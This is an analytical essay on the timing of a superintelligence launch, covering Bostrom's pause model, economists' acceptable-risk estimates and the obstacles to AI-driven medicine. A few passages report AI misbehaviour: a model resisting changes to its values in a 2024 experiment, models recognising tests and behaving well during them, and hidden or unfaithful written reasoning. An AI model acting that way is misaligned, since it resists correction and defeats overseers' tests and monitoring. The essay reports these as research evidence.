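Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it is built, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid safety progress as soon as AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns.

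In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, and at 25% a year for the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20%, for example, drops by almost half, to 10.5%, in the first 1.3 years.

In Bostrom's model, if AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. It would be 3.6 months at a 5% risk and 6.3 years at 80%. These three lengths recur throughout his results because he assumes that safety progress slows down at those points, so they should not be read as forecasts.

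Correcting the death rate affects the recommendation of a short pause less than it affected the eight-month wait. With a starting risk of 20% and progress that slows to 5% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years at either death rate. The pause is short because researchers soon run out of easy improvements, not because of the number of people dying.

Bostrom also asks whether developers should try to reach AGI sooner. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and each of those years lowers the risk by 10%. With a starting risk of 20%, he finds it best to get AGI at once and launch 1.3 years later, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would then get the rapid progress that follows AGI without first spending five years on slower work.

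The advice to hurry is less secure than the advice to pause. In the same scenario, someone who cared only about length of life and faced the present death rate would do best to launch AGI in five or six years, and it would exist by about then without any hurry.

Both parts of the strategy depend on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no measurements. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023 fits Bostrom's assumption. A pause after AGI exists also requires its developer to keep rivals from launching first. Bostrom puts the leading company's advantage at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement among competitors or between governments. He lists many ways such a pause could backfire and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

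Developers might also learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. In another version of the model, they start with no idea whether the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test. Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. If AGI existed today and progress slowed to 5% a year, testing would move the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slowed only to 10%, testing would bring the launch forward by about two years, at a slightly higher risk. Developers would gain on balance in both cases, because they could release systems that kept passing and hold back those that failed. This assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well until it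 is over.

### If medicine improves before the launch

Narrow AI enters the model through the death rate, because medical tools that keep more people alive during the wait move the best launch date back. The size of the effect follows from the corrected formula, again with a risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year:

| Fall in the death rate before launch | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
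| None | 11.4 years | 6.0% |
| 9% (half of cancer deaths) | 12.3 years | 5.4% |
| One quarter | 14.3 years | 4.4% |
| One half | 18.7 years | 2.8% |

Halving deaths from cancer would therefore justify about one more year of waiting, and halving deaths from all causes about seven. Whether to wait beyond the eleventh year depends on how many people are dying that year, so medical researchers would have about a decade to achieve these reductions with the tools, though achieving them sooner would save more lives.

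Bostrom considers a more extreme case where the death rate falls to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. Medicine would then already have reduced deaths as much as he expects superintelligence to. The table gives his best pauses if AGI existed today and progress slowed to 5% a year. All three columns assume risk aversion and that life after launch is twice as good as life before it.

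| Extinction risk when AGI exists | Death rate of 2.5%, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1/1,400, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1/1,400, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At 3% discounting, eliminating ageing does not lengthen the best pause when the risk is 20%. People in this version of the model no longer worry about dying during the wait, but they still want the better life to start soon. Halving the discount rate makes them much more willing to wait. Someone who did not discount and expected life to be no better after the launch would have no reason to launch while the risk was still falling.

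People could reasonably wait longer even before the new medicine arrived, if they were confident it was coming. In Bostrom's example, they expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as now die in less than ten years, because the death rate would be ordinary for the first five years and roughly a tenth of that for the other 45.

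Bostrom doubts that mortality will fall so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase, because weaker AI systems could help people make biological weapons or start wars. If mortality doubled, the best pause at a risk of 20% would drop from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

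One reader complained that Bostrom admits a breakthrough against ageing could greatly change the best date but never estimates how likely one is. His main tables treat the chance as zero. Bostrom gave no estimate in his reply, but he agreed in the same discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, and he hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He argued that if more capable AI brings better medicine, that is another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, a conclusion Aguirre and Javorsky would not draw.

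### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the extinction risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader used this to raise the sharpest objection to the whole method. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for another 1,400 years. People would have an average of 42 years left, more than the 40 they have now, so the simple model favours a launch that almost everyone would call an atrocity.

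The reader then compared this with a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The two score the same in the model, but killing 97% of people for certain leaves survivors who can have children and continue what people value. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the launch is worse.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add risk aversion and other considerations. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The certain killing would also produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived for centuries, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

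His first answer is mostly fair, although the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". But it does not defend the later models. As the reader noted, in the basic timing model, a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year lead to a launch when the risk is 32%. Replacing that gamble with the certain death of 32% of humanity still seems monstrous. At the present death rate, the risk at launch would be much lower, but the same comparison would apply to whatever risk remained.

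His second answer is more persuasive about the atrocity than about the gamble. Developers who launch a system they think has a 32% chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue. The two cases do differ in equality, because in the gamble everyone lives or dies together. But that is also why the gamble could end humanity, and the person-affecting view gives humanity's end no weight beyond the deaths themselves. Häggström also raises the question of consent, since the victims in either case might reasonably ask who had agreed to the launch.

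The model's results depend heavily on ignoring future generations. The reader who rebuilt the model also supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. In the 20% case, even with a death rate of 2.5%, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

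## How much risk other models accept, and how much safety time buys

In Bostrom's model, the reward for a successful launch is longer life. Economists who study advanced AI usually start with income instead, and ask what risk of extinction people should accept to become much richer. Their answers range from far below 1% to more than 90%, depending on their assumptions.

### Extra income against extinction

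In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner choosing how many years to use an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so the planner switches it on. If the yearly risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and the planner would never use it.

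As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

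With γ at 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times as rich and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the risk is 2%.

The rule also suggests that poor people should accept larger risks than rich people. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption. For that person, even a 2% yearly risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so the AI is worth using.

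### When AI also lowers the death rate

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", so in a second model he instead calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction that the planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
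|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling and people are already fairly close to it. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% mortality brings the total discount rate to 2%. Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 25% chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain (1 − 1.5/2), and faster growth accounts for the last few percentage points of acceptable risk.

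Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress and γ is 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase occurs because the population grows faster when fewer people die. But Jones points out that even with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would double the number of people alive, so a planner maximizing total wellbeing would accept a 50% risk.

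This result is compatible with Bostrom's 2003 argument that a tiny reduction in risk can justify a very long delay, because Jones's planner must either take the AI now or do without its medicine forever. A planner who cared that much about the future would wait ten years if waiting lowered the risk by even one percentage point. Jones says it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), an online post named after Jones's paper, Houlden added pauses to his model. A correction to the post in August 2025 reported an error in the original code. With the new code, pausing is the best choice for some input values.

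### From 97% to 0.28%

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets a much stricter limit. In its main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner should then build the AI only if the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below 0.28%. (The paper prints 0.0028% in one sentence, but its own results give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

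In this model, the planner would also accept an AI that was certain to end humanity eventually, but only if extinction were at least 196 years away. This is the same limit, because at 3% discounting everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of the future. The planner would accept a 1.2% chance that an AI seemed safe at first but had a fault that nobody could correct and that would kill everyone after 50 years.

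These limits depend on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner treat life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. With γ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have little reason to risk their lives for more. A year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for a single year of life, whereas Jones cites values of around $10 million for all the remaining years of a 40-year-old American. Reducing the value of a year of life to six years' consumption, with nothing else changed, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

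Growiec and Prettner also leave out medicine. They concede that the gamble would look better if AI removed other threats to survival, but they think those threats are tiny compared with the danger from AI. That is a fair comparison between causes of extinction, but it ignores the people who die of disease every year. If AI lowered the death rate by half a percentage point, and so lowered the model's discount rate from 3% to 2.5%, the planner would accept a risk of about 17%, even with the very high value they place on life.

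Bostrom's 97% comes from the same kind of comparison, but it assumes a far larger medical gain and no discounting. The table goes from his assumptions to theirs. The second and third rows are calculations with the same formula, and the other rows are results from the papers.

| What AI provides | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Remaining life of 1,400 years instead of 40, no discounting (Bostrom) | 97% |
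| The same, with 1% discounting | 69% |
| Half the death rate and no extra income, with 1% discounting | 25% |
| 10% growth and no medical gain, γ = 2 (Jones) | 4.9% |
| 30% growth and no medical gain, γ = 1.5, very high value of life (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.28% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AI would do for people. Someone who expects it to end ageing has little reason to adopt the 0.28% limit, and someone who expects it only to increase wealth has no reason to adopt the 97% limit. All the figures in the table, including Bostrom's 97%, compare having AI with never having it, so they don't show when to launch it.

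### Paying to lower the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

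The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. At most half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the calculation includes one future generation as large as the present population, rather than only people now alive, the best spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

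Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones drew them at random ten million times, with the risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but in the other third it was usually zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The 8.1% is only as reliable as the ranges Jones drew from. He treats every level of effectiveness, from useless to almost perfect, as equally likely, and there is little experience to narrow that down. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and that some 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. One per cent of American GDP is thousands of times that spending. The calculation is a strong reason to spend far more than $50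 million, but it doesn't show whether researchers could make good use of 8% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates are even larger. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption would grow by 30% a year and return to its present level in about seven years.

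### Other dangers during the wait

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, gives a rule for weighing the risk from AI against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that superintelligence might help to prevent. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, and p(t) the risk of a launch after t years. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

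e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Binder's rule is to wait as long as the yearly proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p(t), exceeds h. If safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to h/(h + r).

Suppose h is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. Humanity should then wait 29 years, until the risk is a little under 1%. People now alive would do best to wait only about 11 years, because many of them would die during a longer wait.

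A government that feared for its survival might wait even less. If it saw a 1% chance each year that its enemies would destroy it, under the same rule it would launch at a risk of nearly 9%. Better safety methods could do harm if they lowered the risk just enough for such a government to launch, while leaving it far too high for everyone else.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses published estimates to compare these other dangers with AI. The risk from some of them, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and climate change, builds up steadily. Together they add about 0.003% a year to the chance of an existential catastrophe, so if they were the only other dangers, he thinks we could delay AI for a thousand years.

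New technologies are a bigger worry. The estimates McAleese uses put the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, excluding AI, at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year, though a discovery in synthetic biology could raise the danger suddenly. Superintelligence could help people handle these technologies safely, which is an argument for building it early. McAleese replies that hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe. He would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies, but biologists use some of the same methods to develop medicines, so slowing them could also do harm by delaying treatments.

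McAleese guesses that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He says these guesses only need to be right to within a factor of ten. That is reasonable for a comparison with 0.003% a year, but not for one with deaths from disease. At a risk of 50%, people now alive gain from waiting only if the risk falls by more than about 0.3 points a year. They should wait for decades if McAleese's guess of one point is right, but launch immediately if the true figure is 0.1 points.

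### How fast safety work lowers the risk

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so everyone who calculates a best launch date has to assume one. In Jones's spending example, the risk falls by a third in ten years with almost a sixth of GDP devoted to the problem, which implies a rate of about 4% a year.

Surveys of experts are a poor substitute for measuring the risk. McAleese cites one in which the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Jones cites a later survey of more than 2,500 researchers, in which the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The estimates didn't fall between the two surveys, but that doesn't mean safety work has failed. Researchers who expect AI in 2050 may already allow for the safety work they expect before then, so their answers could stay the same even if that work went well.

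Safety research may progress faster because more people are working on alignment than a few years ago and because, as Amodei noted, they can learn more from current models. AI may also take over much of the research. According to Growiec and Prettner, the industry's main plan is to have each generation of AI help train and oversee a slightly more capable successor. If that works, safety research will speed up as models improve, but capability research may speed up too.

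Other evidence suggests that safety work is getting harder. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. They also claim experts agree that training models on people's judgements of their answers, a common method today, will not work for far more capable systems. Models such as Astra can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to check them. This check would be much less useful if later models reasoned in a form that people could not read, or wrote down reasons that were not their real ones.

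This evidence cannot be turned into a yearly percentage reduction in risk. The formulas require an estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the chance that a launch kills everyone, but the evidence concerns how models behave and how much work they can do. If AI doubled safety researchers' output, the risk would not halve if most of the extra papers dealt with minor faults. Models that misbehave half as often in this year's tests may be safer, or may just be better at recognising tests. Researchers who discover a new kind of deception may raise their estimate of the risk even though the discovery brings a solution closer.

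The system developers would launch also changes from year to year. If they keep making it more capable, the danger may grow faster than safety research can reduce it, making a later launch riskier. The same research could lower the risk every year if developers stopped at a fixed level of capability. The rate of progress on safety while companies are racing would therefore be a poor guide to what a pause could achieve.

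We can still work out how precisely people need to know the rate. The table assumes a starting risk of 20%. The middle column uses Bostrom's formula with the current death rate, and the last column uses Binder's rule with a 0.1% annual risk from other dangers.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait if only humanity's survival matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
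| 5% | 10.7 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 11.4 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 7 years |

If safety work lowers the risk by between 5% and 20% a year, the best wait for people now alive is roughly nine to eleven years, so a rough estimate of the rate would be good enough. The exact rate matters much more when progress is slow. If the risk falls by less than about 2.6% a year, launching immediately is best for them. That threshold drops to 0.6% if the starting risk is 50%, and rises to 12% if the starting risk is 5%.

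## What limits medical progress

Bostrom and Jones both find that the acceptable risk depends heavily on what AI would do for patients, which both assume rather than estimate. Estimating it requires working out what holds medicine back today. If medicine is short of clever researchers, AI could supply them in vast numbers, and delaying AI would lead to many deaths. A delay would lead to fewer deaths if the shortage is of data, trial patients or money, because even a brilliant AI would have to wait for them.

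### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI, which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the results Amodei imagines include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

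Amodei thinks people misjudge AI's value to biology because they picture it as a tool for analysing data. He imagines a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new methods. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

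He gives several reasons to think that talent is the limit. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often had little money. And most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

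Some of this evidence has other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery usually get better laboratories and more funding, which helps them make the next. Researchers spent part of the 25 years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria. Amodei also mentions that the scientific community was slow to support the work behind mRNA vaccines, which is an institutional failure that more talented people would not have corrected without funding.

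The forecast also depends on the half of progress that comes from routine work rather than major discoveries. Suppose AI makes the major discoveries ten times as fast and everything else continues at today's speed. If the two halves contribute independently, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and 50 years of progress takes about nine years. But if each discovery needs routine work that takes as long as it does now, the same progress takes 27.5 years, with 2.5 years for the discoveries and 25 for the routine work. Amodei's five-year forecast is possible only if AI speeds up the routine work as well, and he expects AI to improve nearly everything biologists do.

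He concedes that AI could not speed up everything equally. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years. Biological data are noisy, and protein measurements may not show which cells the proteins came from. Some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten.

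### Scarce data and no rules to compute from

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, has a personal stake in a cure for cancer: she carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she still hopes for delays to AI, partly because she doubts that it will cure cancer soon. In chess, a program can play itself endlessly, try anything and see exactly what happens. Mathematics and coding are similar, and AI has improved rapidly at both. That progress is a poor guide to how soon AI will cure cancer, because cancer researchers have limited data, cannot experiment freely on patients, and see only imperfectly what goes wrong inside a cell.

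Javorsky also contrasts biology with physics, where scientists know the basic laws. She argues that biology has no such laws from which an AI could work out a treatment, so researchers have to measure. She writes that simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe, even if computer chips covered the Earth. Her estimate rules out only full simulation, which is the crudest approach. AlphaFold can predict protein shapes without simulating how proteins fold, though it relies on decades of good measurements, which supports her broader point.

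Comparable data are rare elsewhere. American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, according to Javorsky. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work, so an AI trained on the published literature would also learn its errors.

More data of the same kind may not be enough. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best current method measures about 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. No instrument can yet measure a living cell broadly and quickly without harming it. If Plesa is right, biology needs a new instrument, which is the kind of invention Amodei expects AI to make more often.

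### Flat approvals and rising costs

Javorsky also argues that biomedical knowledge has grown exponentially while cancer mortality and the number of new drugs each year have stayed largely flat. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she adds that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip, so a million more would achieve little.

Her measure of knowledge is unreliable. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. A clarification published with the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) traces the figure to a 2011 paper that gives no method. Doubling every 73 days would multiply knowledge 32-fold each year, so the figure can't measure anything useful to a doctor. And if most findings fail to replicate, much of the growth was in publications rather than knowledge.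 Flat approvals would then be weak evidence of what a large increase in real understanding could do.

She is also too pessimistic about results. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke. According to the Center's clarifications, doctors can also now cure hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

The rising cost of drugs is better evidence for her view. According to *Must AI cure cancer?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the cost of developing a medicine has roughly doubled every nine years. That rate implies about a 47-fold rise over 50 years, during which scientists' tools improved enormously. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, reports that the trend seems to have eased in the last decade. One reason is that genetics has helped companies choose better drugs, which suggests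 that knowledge helps. Another is that companies now do more work on cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often require less evidence.

### One drug from target to patient

Suppose a company wants a new drug for osteoporosis, which makes older people's bones fragile. Its scientists first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change. They then make and test molecules until they find one that affects the target without poisoning cells.

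Next they give the molecule to rats. Teslo explains in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to Amodei, that rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and that their responses predict patients' responses unusually well. Animals are a poor guide to most other diseases. Javorsky says that 97% of mouse cures fail in humans.

The company then tests the drug in people. Phase I trials check its safety and dose, typically in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that it works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III trials must show that it prevents fractures. Even old people with weak bones break them fairly rarely, so the company enrols 10,000 to 16,000 participants and follows them for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. If the drug succeeds, regulators review the results before doctors can prescribe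 it.

Drug trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug, according to Teslo. Faster, Please! reports that the whole development process takes 10 to 15 years and typically costs over $2 billion. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. Of those that reach Phase III, 57.8% pass it, which implies that roughly one in six of the drugs that enter trials reaches Phase III and that most failures come earlier.

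### How much time each improvement would save

We assume that one drug takes 12 years, with four before trials, seven in trials and one in regulatory review. Teslo's estimate supports the seven years in trials, but the other two figures are assumptions. The second column of the table shows how long a drug takes if it succeeds.

Patients with an untreatable disease care more about when the first successful drug arrives. Suppose companies start work on one candidate a year and each has an independent chance p of succeeding. On average, 1/p − 1 candidates fail before one succeeds. If p is 10%, the successful candidate starts an average of nine years after the first one. It then takes 12 years to develop, so it reaches patients an average of 21 years after work on the first candidate began.

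| Change | Years for one successful drug | Average years until a disease has its first drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 21 |
| Discovery and laboratory work become instant | 8 | 17 |
| Trial success doubles to 20% | 12 | 16 |
| Trials take half as long | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| Trials take one year | 6 | 15 |
| Instant discovery, and ten candidates a year | 8 | 8.9 |
| Instant discovery, 20% success and one-year trials | 2 | 6 |

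Instant discovery shortens the route to a treatment by a third. A higher trial success rate doesn't speed up a drug that would have worked anyway, but it brings the first treatment five years sooner because fewer candidates fail before it. Teslo criticises Amodei for confusing the success rate of trials with their speed. She is right that they are different, but improving either would help patients who have no treatment.

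Of the three improvements, starting more candidates produces the largest gain, but that gain is also the least certain. Ten candidates aimed at the same mistaken target would probably all fail, and testing them would take about ten times as many patients, doctors and dollars as testing one.

Companies may invest little in a disease even when it has good drug candidates, as with osteoporosis. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, well above the average, but Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development, which she blames on the cost of the trials. Existing osteoporosis drugs are also cheap and fairly effective, so companies have less to gain from a new one.

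In blood cancers, regulators usually accept an early sign of benefit, so trials are shorter. A 2015 study found that these cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, and estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Shorter trials would therefore bring more candidate treatments as well as quicker results.

### Whether trials postpone cures or limit their number

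Long trials alone, like a slow roll-out, postpone the deaths caused by a delay but do not reduce their number. A delay causes fewer deaths if hospitals and regulators can handle only a limited number of new drugs. Suppose they could run only 10% more trials than they do today, and AI-developed drugs were no more likely to succeed than today's. Medicine would then progress only 1.1 times as fast with AI, and by the formula used earlier, T × (1 − 1/k), a two-year delay to AI would postpone later cures by about two months. If AI also doubled the success rate, those trials would produce 2.2 times as many successful drugs as today's, and a two-year delay would postpone cures by 13 months.

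In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could process them, and that the pipeline would "get jammed up". That would limit the number of cures as well as delay them. His forecast of a century's progress in a decade therefore requires governments to reform drug approval, or AI to make trials much easier.

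### How well the drugs work

Amodei expects trials to become easier because better drugs are easier to test. He argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need a large study to tell whether it helps.

The statistics support him. A trial of a drug against fractures has to run until enough participants have broken a bone. With two equal groups and the usual standards of proof, the number of fractures it needs is roughly

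31 / (ln h)²

where h is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures (h = 0.7) needs about 250, whereas one that prevents 80% (h = 0.2) needs about 12. If a trial would take four years to record the 250, a trial of the same size could record the 12 in a little over three months, provided the drug worked at once. In practice it would take longer, because bone heals slowly and regulators would also want to watch for side effects. Still, a drug's quality does affect how long its trial must last, which Teslo's distinction between success and speed leaves out. She does mention in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming.

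Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because showing an effect on mortality would mean following large numbers of people for decades. That is roughly true of a mild treatment given in middle age, but a strong treatment given in old age could be tested much faster. To detect a 10% cut in the death rate, a trial would need about 2,800 deaths, which would take well over a decade among 20,000 volunteers in their fifties. If a drug halved the death rate of 85-year-olds, of whom 10% now die each year, the trial would need only about 65 deaths, and these would occur among 1,000 volunteers in less than a year.

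Slow trials are a much better objection to modest forecasts than to Bostrom's. If superintelligence could make old people young again, doctors would see it within months, but they might need decades to be sure that AI had slowed ageing a little.

Teslo doubts that AI can find such powerful drugs from today's data, which come mostly from cells and animals. Small early trials could supply better data because they show how a drug behaves in the human body, but those trials take time too. Until AI has those data, the drugs it designs may be no easier to test than today's, even if later ones are.

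### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show what happens when discovery is nearly instant. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Amodei puts the time to approval at nine months. If design took three days of that, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought approval forward by three days, or about 1% of the total time.

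Scientists could design the vaccine so quickly because they had already spent decades learning how to make mRNA vaccines. More intelligence in the 1990s might have shortened that work by years. The example therefore shows only that testing and manufacturing take most of the time once the underlying research is done, not that intelligence matters little.

It also shows how fast testing can go. The mRNA vaccines prevented more than nine in ten cases in their main trials, and the virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months. Governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. Amodei thinks the vaccines should have taken only about two months. That would have required regulators to rely on antibody levels or let researchers infect people deliberately, because too few volunteers would have caught the virus by then.

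Javorsky answers that Covid runs its course in two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. That is a good reason not to expect nine-month trials for a drug that slows dementia, but a weaker one for a drug that quickly reverses it, since families would notice the improvement.

Distributing the vaccines took much longer than designing them. A year after the first authorisations, most people in low-income countries had not received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and some of the vaccines needed very cold storage, which made them harder to deliver.

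### Treatments that exist but do not reach people

Existing treatments could prevent a large share of the roughly 5 million deaths of young children each year. If that share is four fifths, these treatments could save 4 million children a year, or about 11,000 a day. Halving cancer deaths would save about 5 million people a year, but each child saved would gain many more years of life than a typical cancer patient.

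Many of these children die of diarrhoea, although doctors have treated its most dangerous effect, dehydration, with a solution of sugar and salts since the 1970s. The solution is cheap and anyone can mix it. A better treatment would save few of the children this one never reaches, unless it were also easier to deliver. Similarly, many adults who die of strokes and heart attacks have high blood pressure that cheap pills could have controlled.

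A new cure could meet the same obstacles, and a treatment made separately for each patient would be harder to distribute than a pill. Teslo describes a baby known as KJ, whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but high manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make it hard to repeat.

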